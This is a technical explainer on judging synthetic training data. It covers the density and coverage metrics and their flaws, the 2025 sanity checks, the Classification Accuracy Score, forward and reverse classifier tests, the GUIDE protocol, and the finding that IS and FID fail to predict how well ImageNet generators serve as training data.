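Even with a larger k, a few outliers in the real data can inflate density. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) examined 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, of which ResFlow had the highest density, 2.47. Of the 50,000 spheres around real images, 48,373 contained none of ResFlow's images, but four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on unusual photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a toy ship on a stand. Capping every radius at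 the median reduced the densities of ResFlow and the next four generators in the ranking to 0.00.

This probably explains a finding in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025). Density disagreed strongly with human judgements of realism on the same collection of CIFAR-10 generators, although it agreed with them on ImageNet.

Recall has the opposite weakness, because its spheres surround generated images, which include more outliers. In the last row of the table, the sphere around the stray point at 20 reaches back to 1.5, and this one point raises recall from 0 to 0.6. Naeem and colleagues found the same effect with generated portraits and bedrooms. Adding one highly atypical image for every ten ordinary ones raised recall by more than 11% for portraits and more than 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

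Removing images can raise recall too. When Nishankar and colleagues discarded 80% of their generated brain slices at random, recall rose in every network layer they tested, from 0.086 to 0.308 in one of them, because the remaining slices were further apart and so had larger spheres. The coverage metric fell in every layer, as it should. Because they removed slices at random, the test shows how the metrics respond to a thinner set, but not to the loss of a whole kind of slice. Dufour and colleagues also found that drawing new images from the same generator changed recall about twice as much as counting noise would explain, while the coverage metric varied no more than expected. The coverage metric is safer than recall for a dataset with any stray images.

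### What a perfect generator would score

Naeem and colleagues derived benchmark values for density and coverage. If the real and generated images come from the same distribution, a generated image is equally likely to hold any rank among a real image's neighbours, so its chance of falling inside that image's sphere is k/N. Summing this over the N spheres and dividing by k gives an expected density of 1.

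For the coverage metric, a real sphere is empty only if the k nearest neighbours of its centre, counting real and generated images together, are all real. The expected value is:

1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)]

With large sets of equal size, each neighbour is as likely to be real as generated, so a perfect generator's expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2^k. That is 0.5 at k = 1, 0.875 at k = 3 and 0.969 at k = 5. Naeem and colleagues aimed for at least 0.95 and settled on k = 5 with 10,000 images in each set. The formula holds for any kind of data and any number of features, but precision and recall have no such formula. On two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was only 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97.

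A coverage score is hard to interpret without k. Vashist and colleagues criticise the metric because one generator's score rose from 0.50 at k = 1 to 0.88 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 5. A perfect generator would get almost exactly the same scores, so most of the rise came from the formula. The figures do show that coverage, computed on 10,000 images with Inception features, could not distinguish this generator's output from real data. The generator's recall at k = 1 was 0.44, compared with 0.52 for a set of real photographs.

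A large k also makes generators harder to tell apart by their coverage. *SOL* (2026) compared two text generators. The better one led by 1.9 percentage points on coverage at k = 4 but by only 0.25 points at k = 10, which the paper treats as sensitivity to the neighbourhood size. Reporting coverage at two or three values of k, each with its expected value, guards against choosing the most flattering k.

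The two sets should also be the same size. If a hospital compares 1,000 generated tumour scans with 40 real ones, a perfect generator has an expected coverage of 0.96 at k = 1 and practically 1 at k = 5. A generator that makes some kinds of tumour far too rarely could score almost as well. Computing coverage with 40 generated scans at a time and averaging the results over several draws avoids this.

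Equal sample sizes don't remove the problem completely, because one generated image is enough for a sphere to count as covered. If a generator makes a kind of scan well, but at only a fraction r of its real frequency, the expected coverage of that kind is about 1 − 1/(1 + r)^k. At k = 5, a kind generated at half its real frequency still scores 0.87, and one generated at a tenth of its real frequency scores 0.38.

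*CADMA* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which each generated image can cover at most one real image. In a test that moved images from nine CIFAR-10 classes into the tenth, this count was off by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.24 for the coverage metric. The comparison favours the new count, because the correct answer in that test was the share of real images with a generated counterpart, which is nearly what the count measures. A stricter count matters most for a dataset that someone will use as it stands. A developer who can generate more images of a rare kind may care only whether the generator can make that kind at all.

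### Reading density and coverage together

High density with low coverage suggests support collapse. StyleGAN has a truncation setting that keeps its latent codes near the centre, which makes its portraits cleaner but less varied. When Naeem and colleagues tightened it, density and precision rose while coverage and recall fell. Poor images can also produce high density with low coverage. ResFlow had very high density and only about 3% coverage, but its images were poor rather than repetitive. Recalculating density with capped radii distinguishes support collapse from poor image quality.

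If density and coverage are both low, the generated images probably lie away from the real ones altogether. The cause may be the generator, but it may also be a difference in file format or resizing method, which is quicker to check. Low density with coverage near its expected value suggests that the generator covers most of the range of the real images but also makes many unrealistic ones, which filtering could remove.

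Two good scores don't rule out copying. A coverage score of 1.00 at k = 5 with equal set sizes is suspicious, because fresh real images would score about 0.97.

Density is best compared between sets of the same size. Fox and colleagues show that it approaches 1 for any generator as the sample and k grow, provided the real distribution extends everywhere the generator puts images. Values well above 1 arise partly because, with limited samples and many features, a central image falls inside many spheres.

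The coverage metric reveals missing classes much better than it reveals lost variety within a class. When Fox and colleagues removed ImageNet classes from a generated set, 100 at a time, coverage fell clearly. They then raised a diffusion model's guidance, which makes the images within each class more alike, and coverage hardly changed. A typical image of a class lies inside the spheres around many real images, so a few typical images can cover most of the class. They propose a separate measure, based on how close generated images lie to one another, which did change with guidance.

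Vashist and colleagues average distances instead of using spheres. Their fidelity score is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and their coverage score is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. In the worked example, fidelity is 0.5 and coverage is 2.5. The scores change even when images get only slightly worse, and a user can trace them to particular images. However, outliers are a problem here too, since the outlier at 10 contributes 8.5 of the 12.5 units of distance averaged in the coverage score. The distances also have no fixed scale.

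### The 2025 sanity checks

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. They tested six pairs of metrics:

- precision and recall
- density and the coverage metric
- α-precision and β-recall, which estimate a dataset's range with one large sphere, at several sizes
- precision cover and recall cover, which require several points in a sphere instead of one
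- symmetric precision and recall, which take the lower of two counts; symmetric recall is the lower of recall and the coverage metric
- probabilistic precision and recall, in which a point counts for less the further it lies from a sphere's centre

The 15 checks used artificial data, mostly with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points, and averaged the results over ten repeats. A program then judged the results against fixed criteria. In the simplest check, the generated data moves past the real data, from far on one side to far on the other. To meet the purpose criterion, a metric's score must be at least 0.2 higher at the midpoint, where the two datasets match, than at either end. To meet the bounds criterion, the score must be within 0.05 of 1 at the midpoint and of 0 at the ends. A metric has to meet the criteria in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

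The coverage metric got these results:

| Check | Purpose | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generated data slides past the real data | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with one outlier | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with an extra variable that has extreme values | Pass | Pass |
| Groups disappear one at a time | Pass | Pass |
| Nine of ten groups shrink together | Pass | Pass |
| One wide group replaces two | Fail | Pass |
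| Generated data too narrow or too wide | Fail | Fail |
| Generator adds invented groups | Fail | Fail |
| Real and generated data on shells of different radius | Fail | Fail |
| A ball and the ring around it | Fail | Fail |
| One differing dimension among many identical ones | Fail | Fail |
| Rounded against continuous numbers | Fail | Fail |

It also passed both criteria in a check of whether changing a variable's units affects the score. It failed all the criteria in the last two checks, which used partly overlapping cubes and varied the number of points. In total it passed 13 of 30 criteria, tied with recall cover for the most of any diversity metric. No metric had settled by 1,000 points, and many were still changing at around 10,000.

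Some of these failures matter for images. In the shell check, the real points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in up to 128 dimensions, and are typically about 1.4 apart. A generated point near the centre is only about 1 from each of them, so it falls inside the sphere drawn around every real point. Precision and coverage are then perfect, and with 1,000 real points and k = 5 the density is 1,000/5 = 200, about the highest value that Räisä and colleagues saw. Real features aren't arranged so neatly, but a generator that makes bland, average images could score well for the same reason.

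In the check with one differing dimension, the real and generated data differ by six standard deviations in that dimension and match in up to 1,000 others, as when a small lesion affects only a few features. All 12 metrics failed to track this difference. With 1,000 matching dimensions, it raises the typical distance between two points only from about 44.7 to 45.1, which is too small a change to detect with metrics based on spheres around data points.

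The check with invented groups is more debatable. The generator makes all five real groups and adds five that don't exist, and the criterion expects coverage to stay near 1. But the number of generated points is fixed, so the real groups get only half of them, and the formula predicts a fall to about 0.87. Salvy and colleagues argue that this fall is correct, and it seems right for training data, because half the items are wasted.

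### Whether any score is good enough

From these results, Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. The metrics often fail to give 0 or 1 even when that is obviously the correct value, and the best achievable value can change with the number of dimensions. For example, an α-precision of 0.5 was the best possible in 64 dimensions but indicated bad data in fewer dimensions.

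Their checklist for practitioners has eight questions:

- Do you want an absolute judgement? No current metric supports one.
- Did choices in preparing the data change the size of the real set? Test how the scores vary with size.
- Do dropped, merged or invented groups matter? Prefer precision, probabilistic precision and probabilistic recall.
- Do outliers matter? Avoid precision, recall and symmetric precision.
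- Could the difference lie in one dimension among many? All current metrics do badly.
- Must the score distinguish rounded from continuous numbers? All do badly here too.
- Could the two distributions lie on surfaces close together? Prefer symmetric precision, symmetric recall and α-precision.
- Do the distributions have complex shapes? Avoid precision cover and prefer β-recall.

Probabilistic recall passed more of the purpose criteria than the coverage metric (7 of 14 against 5), but fewer of the bounds criteria (2 of 13 against 7). It may be better at showing which of two generators drops more groups, but its value is harder to interpret on its own.

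A metric can be useful without being perfect, and Räisä and colleagues say they don't expect a useful metric to pass every check. But they argue that users must know the flaws, because real data probably contains several of the difficulties at once, and any one of them could make a score uninformative. This is a good reason to distrust a single coverage score of 0.8, but a weaker reason to avoid comparing two generators on the same real data with the same settings. The coverage metric passed both checks for disappearing groups, the fault most users want it to find.

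Salvy and colleagues tried to make scores interpretable without comparing generators. Their clipped versions of density and coverage limit how much any one image can contribute, then rescale the result so that a score of 0.4 means "as good as a mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise". The best CIFAR-10 generators scored about 0.4. A GAN trained on chest X-rays scored 0.06 for density and 0.03 for coverage, which is a clear warning on its own. But the scale measures resemblance in feature space, and it doesn't show how high training data must score to be useful for a classifier.

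When they reran the 2025 benchmark, their clipped coverage passed 14 of the 30 criteria, one more than the original metric. They dispute four of the failures, including two with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 against a threshold of 0.95. Seven results for the older metrics also switched between pass and fail because the benchmark's random seeds differed between sessions, so small differences in the number of passes mean little.

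### Gaps that an overall score can hide

All these metrics measure distance between features, so they miss differences that the network's features don't capture. Vashist and colleagues added visible noise to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the originals using DINOv2. Precision stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, and coverage fell only to 0.99. The test was easy to pass because every damaged photograph had its own original in the reference set, but it shows that a visibly damaged photograph can still fall inside the sphere around a real one.

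A poorly matched network can also make scores too low. Naeem and colleagues evaluated generated recordings that included many different spoken digits. Coverage was 0.020 using a network trained on ImageNet and 0.653 using an untrained network with random weights. They recommend random networks for data unlike photographs. But a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, because a network that picks up fewer differences will also raise it.

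A single score for all classes can hide the loss of a whole class. Suppose the hospital has 4,000 healthy scans and 40 with the tumour, and the generator makes no tumour scans. The coverage metric can fall by at most about 0.01, from 0.97 to 0.96. It may fall less, because tumour scans are sparse, so their spheres are large and may contain generated healthy scans. Quality also varies between classes that are equally common. Vashist and colleagues found that two one-step generators made much better images of cheeseburgers than of hot-air balloons.

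The remedy is to calculate coverage separately for each class, using only that class's real and generated images. In a class with 40 real scans, each scan changes the score by 0.025, and at k = 5 a sphere holds about an eighth of the other scans, so a handful of well-placed generated images could cover the whole class. For a class that small, it is more informative to list the real scans whose spheres contain no generated images and ask a radiologist what they have in common.

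## Testing generated data on the task itself

*How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) compared two GANs trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Both had an FID of 15.6, and five people who compared their images side by side, 500 times in all, showed no significant preference. But a classifier trained on one GAN's images was right on 45.0% of real photographs, while a classifier trained on the other's was right on 26.7%. A classifier trained on real photographs reached 69.4%.

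### The protocol

1. Set aside a real test set before anyone trains a generator.
2. Train the downstream model on the real training data and measure it on the test set. This is the baseline.
3. Train the same model on generated data only and measure it on the same test set.
4. Train it on the real training data plus generated data, and compare the result with the baseline.

The generator must never be trained on the test set. Shmelkov and colleagues kept test images out of GAN training and remarked that a number of GAN papers don't. *Grounding Synthetic Data Generation With Vision and Language Models* (2026) trained its generators only on a fixed partition of 80,182 real samples.

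The generator should also learn from the same real data as the baseline model. Shmelkov and colleagues trained a GAN on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and adding its images to a training set of 2,500 or 5,000 real ones raised the classifier's accuracy. But the GAN had learned from tens of thousands of photographs that the baseline classifier never received. When they trained the GAN on the reduced set alone and added as many generated images as there were real ones, accuracy with 5,000 real photographs fell from 80.9% to 77.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.0% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100.

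Choosing settings for the downstream model also requires real data, from a validation set separate from the test set. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on the real data that the generator missed. This can happen even when the two distributions are extremely close. Suppose the real values are the odd thousandths between 0 and 1 and the generated values are the even ones. Each real value is only 0.001 from a generated one, but a classifier that changes its answer abruptly could be right on every generated value and wrong on every real one.

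Odunlami and colleagues built a classifier of this kind using 32,200 images that four generators had made as counterparts to real ImageNet photographs. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training produced a much smaller gap, and across many network designs the errors on generated and real data tended to rise and fall together. A good score on generated data is therefore some evidence that a classifier will work on real data, but it can't replace testing on real data.

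The amount of data can confuse the comparison in step 4, because a larger training set may help for reasons unrelated to the generator. *Generative Modeling of Complex-Valued Brain MRI Data* (2026) kept the total constant by replacing some real scans with generated scans of the same class and scan type. Repeating step 3 with generated sets of several sizes also helps, because it shows when adding more images stops improving the results. Shmelkov and colleagues' best GAN stopped improving a CIFAR-10 classifier at about 15,000 to 20,000 images, and a weaker one stopped at about 5,000.

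Each comparison needs several random seeds, preferably with a fresh generated set for each, and more than one kind of downstream model. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. With a random forest, data from a plain GAN scored 0.73 and data from a diffusion model scored 0.88. With a small neural network, they scored 0.96 and 0.99, so the two generators would have looked about equally good if only that model had been tested. The paper compares these results with a single real-data baseline of 0.87, but each downstream model needs its own baseline.

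Finally, an evaluation should report results for each class. If a hospital's test set has 4,000 healthy scans and 40 with a tumour, a model that calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate. The hospital needs to know what share of tumours the model finds and how uncertain that share is. If the test set had only ten tumour scans and the model found eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to tell most generators apart.

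### Why replacement and augmentation can disagree

Suppose a hospital has scans of four kinds of tumour. Generator A produces scans of all four, but a fifth of them are badly distorted. Generator B produces perfect scans of only two. A is better for replacing the real scans, because a model trained only on B's scans has no examples of the other two kinds. If the hospital instead adds generated scans to its real ones, which already show all four kinds, A's distorted scans may do more harm than its variety does good, while B's scans add clean examples.

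This is probably what happened in the ImageNet experiment by Ravuri and Vinyals, in which the cleaner, less varied images worked worse as a replacement for real data but better as an addition to it. Someone who plans to augment a dataset should therefore choose a generator by its result in step 4, even if another generator does better in step 3.

### The reasoning behind the Classification Accuracy Score

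Ravuri and Vinyals call the accuracy from step 3 the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). They replace each real training image with a generated image of the same class, train a standard classifier, and test it on real images.

Their argument starts from the best possible classifier. Its answer for an image x depends only on p(y|x), the probability of each class y given that image. By Bayes' rule:

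p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

If a generator reproduces p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, and the classes keep their real proportions, then by Bayes' rule the generated data has the same p(y|x) as the real data, and so the same best answers. More generally, if the generator matched the real data, models trained on its output would do equally well on any task. A drop in accuracy larger than the variation between training runs therefore shows that the generator doesn't match.

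A high CAS doesn't prove that a generator has matched the real distribution. Suppose a generator makes scans with and without tumours, and in each class half the scans are perfect and half are static that looks like no real scan. For any real scan x, p(x|y) and p(x) are both half what they should be. The factor of one half cancels in Bayes' rule, so p(y|x) is still correct, and a classifier with enough data would learn to find tumours. The precision metric would reveal the fault by falling to about 0.5. Shmelkov and colleagues found a similar effect when they corrupted between 1% and 20% of the pixels in real CIFAR-10 training photographs. Classifiers trained on the corrupted photographs did almost as well on clean ones as classifiers trained on clean photographs.

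Accuracy also ignores calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. In Ravuri and Vinyals' example, the correct class has a true probability of 1, but a classifier trained on poor synthetic data gives it only 0.51. The classifier still picks the right class every time, so its accuracy is 100%. Such errors in probability would matter to a hospital that recalls every patient whose scan has more than a 10% chance of showing a tumour. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, would be 0.24 in this example, where 0 is ideal. Ravuri and Vinyals found little practical benefit in switching to it for their comparison, but it takes no extra effort to calculate.

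### Detecting memorised data

A generator that memorised its training set gets the same CAS as the real data. Augmenting the real data with its images helps to expose the memorisation, because the classifier learns almost nothing from copies of images it already has. A lack of gain in step 4 doesn't prove copying, though, because the generated images may be new but poor, or the classifier may already have all the data it can use.

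A copy check measures the distance in feature space from each generated image to its nearest training image, and does the same for held-out real images. If the generated images lie much closer to the training set than the held-out ones do, the generator is probably copying. Looking at the closest pairs also helps, because a network that ignores small details may place two different images close together. Shmelkov and colleagues made this kind of visual comparison by displaying generated images beside their five nearest training photographs.

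### The reverse test

Shmelkov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real data and tested it on generated data. They called this GAN-test, and called the usual direction GAN-train. On its own, the reverse test says nothing about variety, since a generator that makes one memorised image perfectly would do very well. It is more useful beside the forward test, with both compared to the real-data baseline:

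| Train on generated, test on real | Train on real, test on generated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the baseline | Near the baseline | A good match |
| Near the baseline | Far above it | Copies of the training data |
| Far below | Near or above | Too little variety, or images that are too easy |
| Near the baseline | Far below | Useful images with unfamiliar distortions |
| Far below | Far below | Poor images or wrong labels |

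The corrupted photographs belong in the fourth row. They barely affected the forward test, but they cut accuracy in the reverse test from 82% to 15%. In another experiment, Shmelkov and colleagues added faint noise to the CIFAR-10 training photographs and compared the full set with a random 5,000 of them. Accuracy in the reverse test was 95% for both sets. In the forward test it fell from 91% for the full set to 80% for the smaller one, correctly reflecting the smaller set's lower variety. The FID was 27.1 for the full set and 29.6 for the smaller one, a difference that could have come from lower quality, less variety or the smaller sample.

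A large gap in favour of the reverse test is the most important pattern for anyone buying training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to generated classes forming neat, well-separated clusters. A model trained on real data sorts these easily, but they don't show a new model where the difficult boundaries between real classes lie. The paper tested text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that newer ones generally made worse training data when the prompt was just the class name.

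The scores themselves matter, as well as the gap between them. On CIFAR-100, images from PixelCNN++, which builds a picture one pixel at a time, scored 4.8% in the forward test and 27.5% in the reverse one. The reverse score is far below the baseline of 69.4%, so many of the images must have been poor, in addition to lacking variety. Shmelkov and colleagues considered the quality acceptable and the variety low.

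The same pair of tests works on other kinds of data. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses both tests and a real-data baseline to look for mode collapse in synthetic records of network attacks.

### GUIDE: comparing generated data with more real data

A gain of two percentage points from augmentation is hard to interpret by itself. It would be impressive if the same number of extra real scans gained three points, and disappointing if they gained ten. In November 2026, Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, proposed a protocol called GUIDE that makes this comparison. It divides the real data into three parts: one trains the generator and the baseline model, another supplies the extra real data, and the last is the test set. Two of its four scores come from the downstream task:

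- Quality = score with generated data only / score with the first real part only
- Utility = gain from adding generated data / gain from adding the same amount of new real data

Suppose the baseline F1 is 0.70. Training on generated scans alone gives 0.63, adding them to the real scans gives 0.74, and adding new real scans instead gives 0.80. Quality is 0.63/0.70 = 0.9. Utility is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, so adding the generated scans improved F1 40% as much as adding new real ones. Both scores are capped between 0 and 1. Utility is undefined if the extra real data improves the task score by 0.001 or less, because the ratio would then be mostly noise.

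The other two scores compare real and generated data directly. Indistinguishability is high when a classifier can't tell real items from generated ones, and Similarity is high when an item's nearest neighbours within its class are a good mix of both.

Simionescu and Costa first tested GUIDE on artificial data with known faults. As they replaced more of the generated set with copies of the training data, Utility fell steadily, while Similarity, precision, recall, density and the coverage metric all improved. Utility was less dependable when the downstream model changed. The correlation between the share of copies and the fall in Utility was 1.00 with the default settings, but 0.43 in the runs that varied the classifier.

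They then compared two simple ways of making new points from old ones. SMOTE places a new point between two existing points of the same class. Transferred Local Differences takes the step from one point to a neighbour and applies it to a third point, so it can reach beyond the existing data. On a standard problem with two interlocking spirals, both methods had a Quality of 1.00, but Utility was 0.41 for SMOTE and 0.73 for Transferred Local Differences. Utility was also higher for Transferred Local Differences on handwritten 3s and 8s (0.09 against 0.03), but the underlying gains were under a third of a percentage point, so this is weak evidence.

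The table shows some of their results for image generators on CIFAR-10. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and rebuild them, and its output is typically blurry.

| Generator | FID | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model (DDPM) | 6.67 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| StyleGAN2-lite | 19.26 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion model with a transformer | 20.13 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| DCGAN | 21.62 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
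| Convolutional VAE | 182.67 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

StyleGAN2-lite and the transformer model had nearly the same FID, but only the transformer's images helped when added to real ones. DCGAN had the best Inception Score of the nine generators tested but the lowest Quality. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two task scores, Quality and Utility, ranked the diffusion model and StyleGAN2-lite in opposite orders. The diffusion model had a Quality of 0.97 and a Utility of zero, while StyleGAN2-lite had 0.92 and 0.09.

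The downstream model in these image tests was an ensemble of decision trees, which few people would choose for photographs. The generators might rank differently with a modern neural network. In the artificial tests, the share of runs that failed GUIDE's Utility threshold depended on the classifier, ranging from none with two of them to half with another. The thresholds rest on approximations, and Simionescu and Costa say that they are not formal confidence bounds for F1 scores. The rankings also don't include the variation from retraining the generator.

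The three-way split is the main drawback for small datasets. A hospital with 40 tumour scans would have about 13 in each part, too few to train a generator or to measure a gain. It could repeat the process with different splits and average the results, but it would have to retrain the generator each time.

### Retrieving real images as a baseline

Many image generators are trained on huge public collections that may already contain the real images a task needs. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) therefore compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images on which the generator was trained.

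They retrieved images whose captions contained a class name, or whose CLIP features were close to a description of the class. They removed images that also appeared in the test sets, and kept the 30% that best matched their label according to CLIP. They filtered the generated images in the same way, then used each set to fine-tune a CLIP model for five recognition tasks, with at least three seeds for each amount of data.

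Generated images helped most with recognising types of aircraft. Fine-tuning on 139,000 of them raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, but the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved photographs. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

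To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which left the generator's traces on otherwise accurate pictures. For aircraft, any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy, so the traces alone did harm. Even heavily treated photographs were better than fully generated images, which often showed the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, so these errors also contributed.

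Comparing generated images with the retrieval baseline shows whether the generator adds anything to its training data. Without this comparison, an improvement from synthetic images may reflect only the benefit of choosing relevant images, which a search could have provided. Geng and colleagues tested only early versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time, and only CLIP as the downstream model. They also mention earlier research in which Stable Diffusion, once adapted to real medical images, made better training data than the medical images in LAION.

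The retrieval baseline isn't available if the generator's training data is private or undisclosed. If a generator was trained only on a hospital's own scans, retrieval returns those same scans, so the real-data baseline in step 2 already provides this comparison.

### Cost, and tasks that aren't known in advance

The full protocol has four training sets: real data, generated data, real plus generated data, and real plus more real data. With three seeds and two downstream models, that makes 24 training runs for one generator. The runs without generated data are needed only once, so comparing five generators takes 72. At the $15 per ImageNet run that Ravuri and Vinyals quoted in 2019, that is about $1,080. Replacing ImageNet's 1.3 million training images also requires generating 26 times as many images as a typical FID calculation uses. Smaller problems take much less time. Simionescu and Costa's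 evaluation of 10,000 artificial items took about two minutes on an ordinary processor. Developers who need a check while training a generator can use faster measures that don't require training another model, and save the full protocol for the final candidates.

The 2018 survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes classifier-based tests as indirect and heavily dependent on the choice of classifier. However, changing the classifier doesn't always change the ranking of generators. When Shmelkov and colleagues replaced their neural network with random forests on CIFAR-100, the best GAN's score fell from 45.0% to 15.2%, but the four GANs they retested kept the same order. If the buyer knows which model will be used, the test should include it. A ranking that changes between reasonable models suggests that the generators are too close to separate.

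The task may be unknown, for instance when a hospital publishes synthetic scans for anyone to use. Simionescu and Costa suggest making labels from the data, by grouping similar items or marking unusual ones as outliers. However, scores based on such labels can miss duplication. In their example, they labelled 10,000 artificial items as typical or unusual and then replaced more and more of the generated items with duplicates. Quality and Utility stayed at 1.00 throughout, because a model could still learn that one distinction from the duplicates. Indistinguishability fell from 0.24 to zero.

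A publisher in this position should test the data on several tasks that need different information, such as detecting a tumour, outlining it and estimating the patient's age. It should report the results together with the coverage of each class, and its published claim should name the tasks tested.

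## How the scores compared with task results on ImageNet

In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals ran the first large test of the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) against training results on ImageNet. Neither score predicted which generator would make the best training data. Ravuri and Vinyals pointed out that ImageNet classification is the task where the scores should be most likely to predict the usefulness of generated images, because the network behind both was trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

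### Three generators against real photographs

"Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models" compared three generators. BigGAN-deep was one of the strongest GANs of its time. VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into codes, learns to produce new codes, and decodes them into images. The Hierarchical Autoregressive Model (HAM) builds an image one part at a time. Each generator's Classification Accuracy Score is the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier trained only on that generator's images and tested on ImageNet's 50,000 real validation photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the classifier's first guess is right.

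| Training images | Size in pixels | IS | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 | 165 | 1.61 | 68.82% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 71 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128 | 17 | 46.05 | 54.05% |
| Real | 256 | 332 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 43 | 38.05 | 54.83% |

At 256 pixels, VQ-VAE-2 had an FID three times as high as BigGAN-deep's and a much lower IS, but a classifier trained on its images was 12 percentage points more accurate. At 128 pixels, HAM had an FID eleven times as high as BigGAN-deep's, but its images gave a classifier accuracy 13 points higher. These comparisons use the setting that gave BigGAN-deep its best accuracy, so the choice of setting doesn't explain why BigGAN-deep scored lower.

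The paper's abstract swaps two figures when it says that BigGAN-deep lowered top-1 accuracy by 27.9% and top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses) by 41.6%. Top-1 accuracy fell from 73.09% to 42.65%, a relative drop of 41.6%.

GANs don't always make worse training data than other generators. On CIFAR-10, Ravuri and Vinyals found that classifiers trained on images from two GANs reached 71.87% and 76.35% accuracy, compared with 64.02% for PixelCNN and 74.26% for a newer model of the same kind.

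### Classes with no correct answers

The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified all 50 real validation photographs in each of four classes: hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. Compared with training on real photographs, accuracy fell in nearly every other class and rose slightly in only six, including red foxes, strawberries and African elephants.

The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images had no class with 0% accuracy. It beat the one trained on BigGAN-deep images in 87.6% of classes and the one trained on real photographs in 31 classes.

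Ravuri and Vinyals say nobody had reported these failures before. The failures would barely change an overall FID, since four classes make up only 0.4% of the images. Ravuri and Vinyals thought the roughly 1,000 training photographs in each class were too few for a reliable per-class FID or KID. The trained classifier gives a result for every class without extra work.

### One generator at eight settings

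Because the generators differ in many ways, Ravuri and Vinyals also tested a single generator, BigGAN-deep, at several truncation settings. As with StyleGAN, a low truncation value gives cleaner but less varied images.

| Truncation | IS | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 339 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| 0.42 | 325 | 15.93 | 13.30% |
| 0.50 | 316 | 14.37 | 15.66% |
| 0.60 | 300 | 12.41 | 25.51% |
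| 0.80 | 259 | 9.24 | 32.88% |
| 1.00 | 215 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| 1.50 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| 2.00 | 50 | 28.67 | 40.98% |
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.47 | 73.09% |

The IS was highest at a truncation of 0.20, where it exceeded the score of real photographs, but a classifier trained on those images was right only 5.11% of the time. Across the eight settings, the correlation between IS and accuracy was −0.86, so a higher IS usually meant worse training data. The IS doesn't penalise a lack of variety within classes, and low truncation reduces that variety.

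The FID tracked accuracy better than its reported correlation suggests. The paper reports a correlation of 0.16, which would mean that a worse FID went with slightly better training data. But the correlation calculated from the table is −0.16, which is weak, though in the right direction. A correlation also describes this relationship poorly, because the FID improves and then worsens as truncation rises. Over the six settings from 0.20 to 1.00, the correlation is −0.98.

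The setting with the best FID, 1.00, gave accuracy 3.6 points below that of the best setting, while the setting with the best IS gave accuracy 37.5 points below it. FID was most misleading at the extremes. It was worse at 2.00 than at 0.20 (28.67 against 20.75), although the images made at 0.20 were nearly useless for training and those made at 2.00 trained a classifier eight times as accurate. The images made at 2.00 were less realistic but more varied, and poor image quality harmed the classifier much less than repetition did.

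### Reconstructed photographs with a poor FID

Ravuri and Vinyals also used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and rebuild the real training photographs, with results that looked nearly identical to the originals. A classifier trained on the rebuilt photographs reached 69.90% accuracy, 3.2 points below one trained on the originals. But the FID was 8.69, compared with 2.47 for the originals, and the IS was 204, compared with 332. Both scores rated the rebuilt photographs worse than BigGAN-deep's images at a truncation of 1.00, even though a classifier trained on those images reached only 39.07%.

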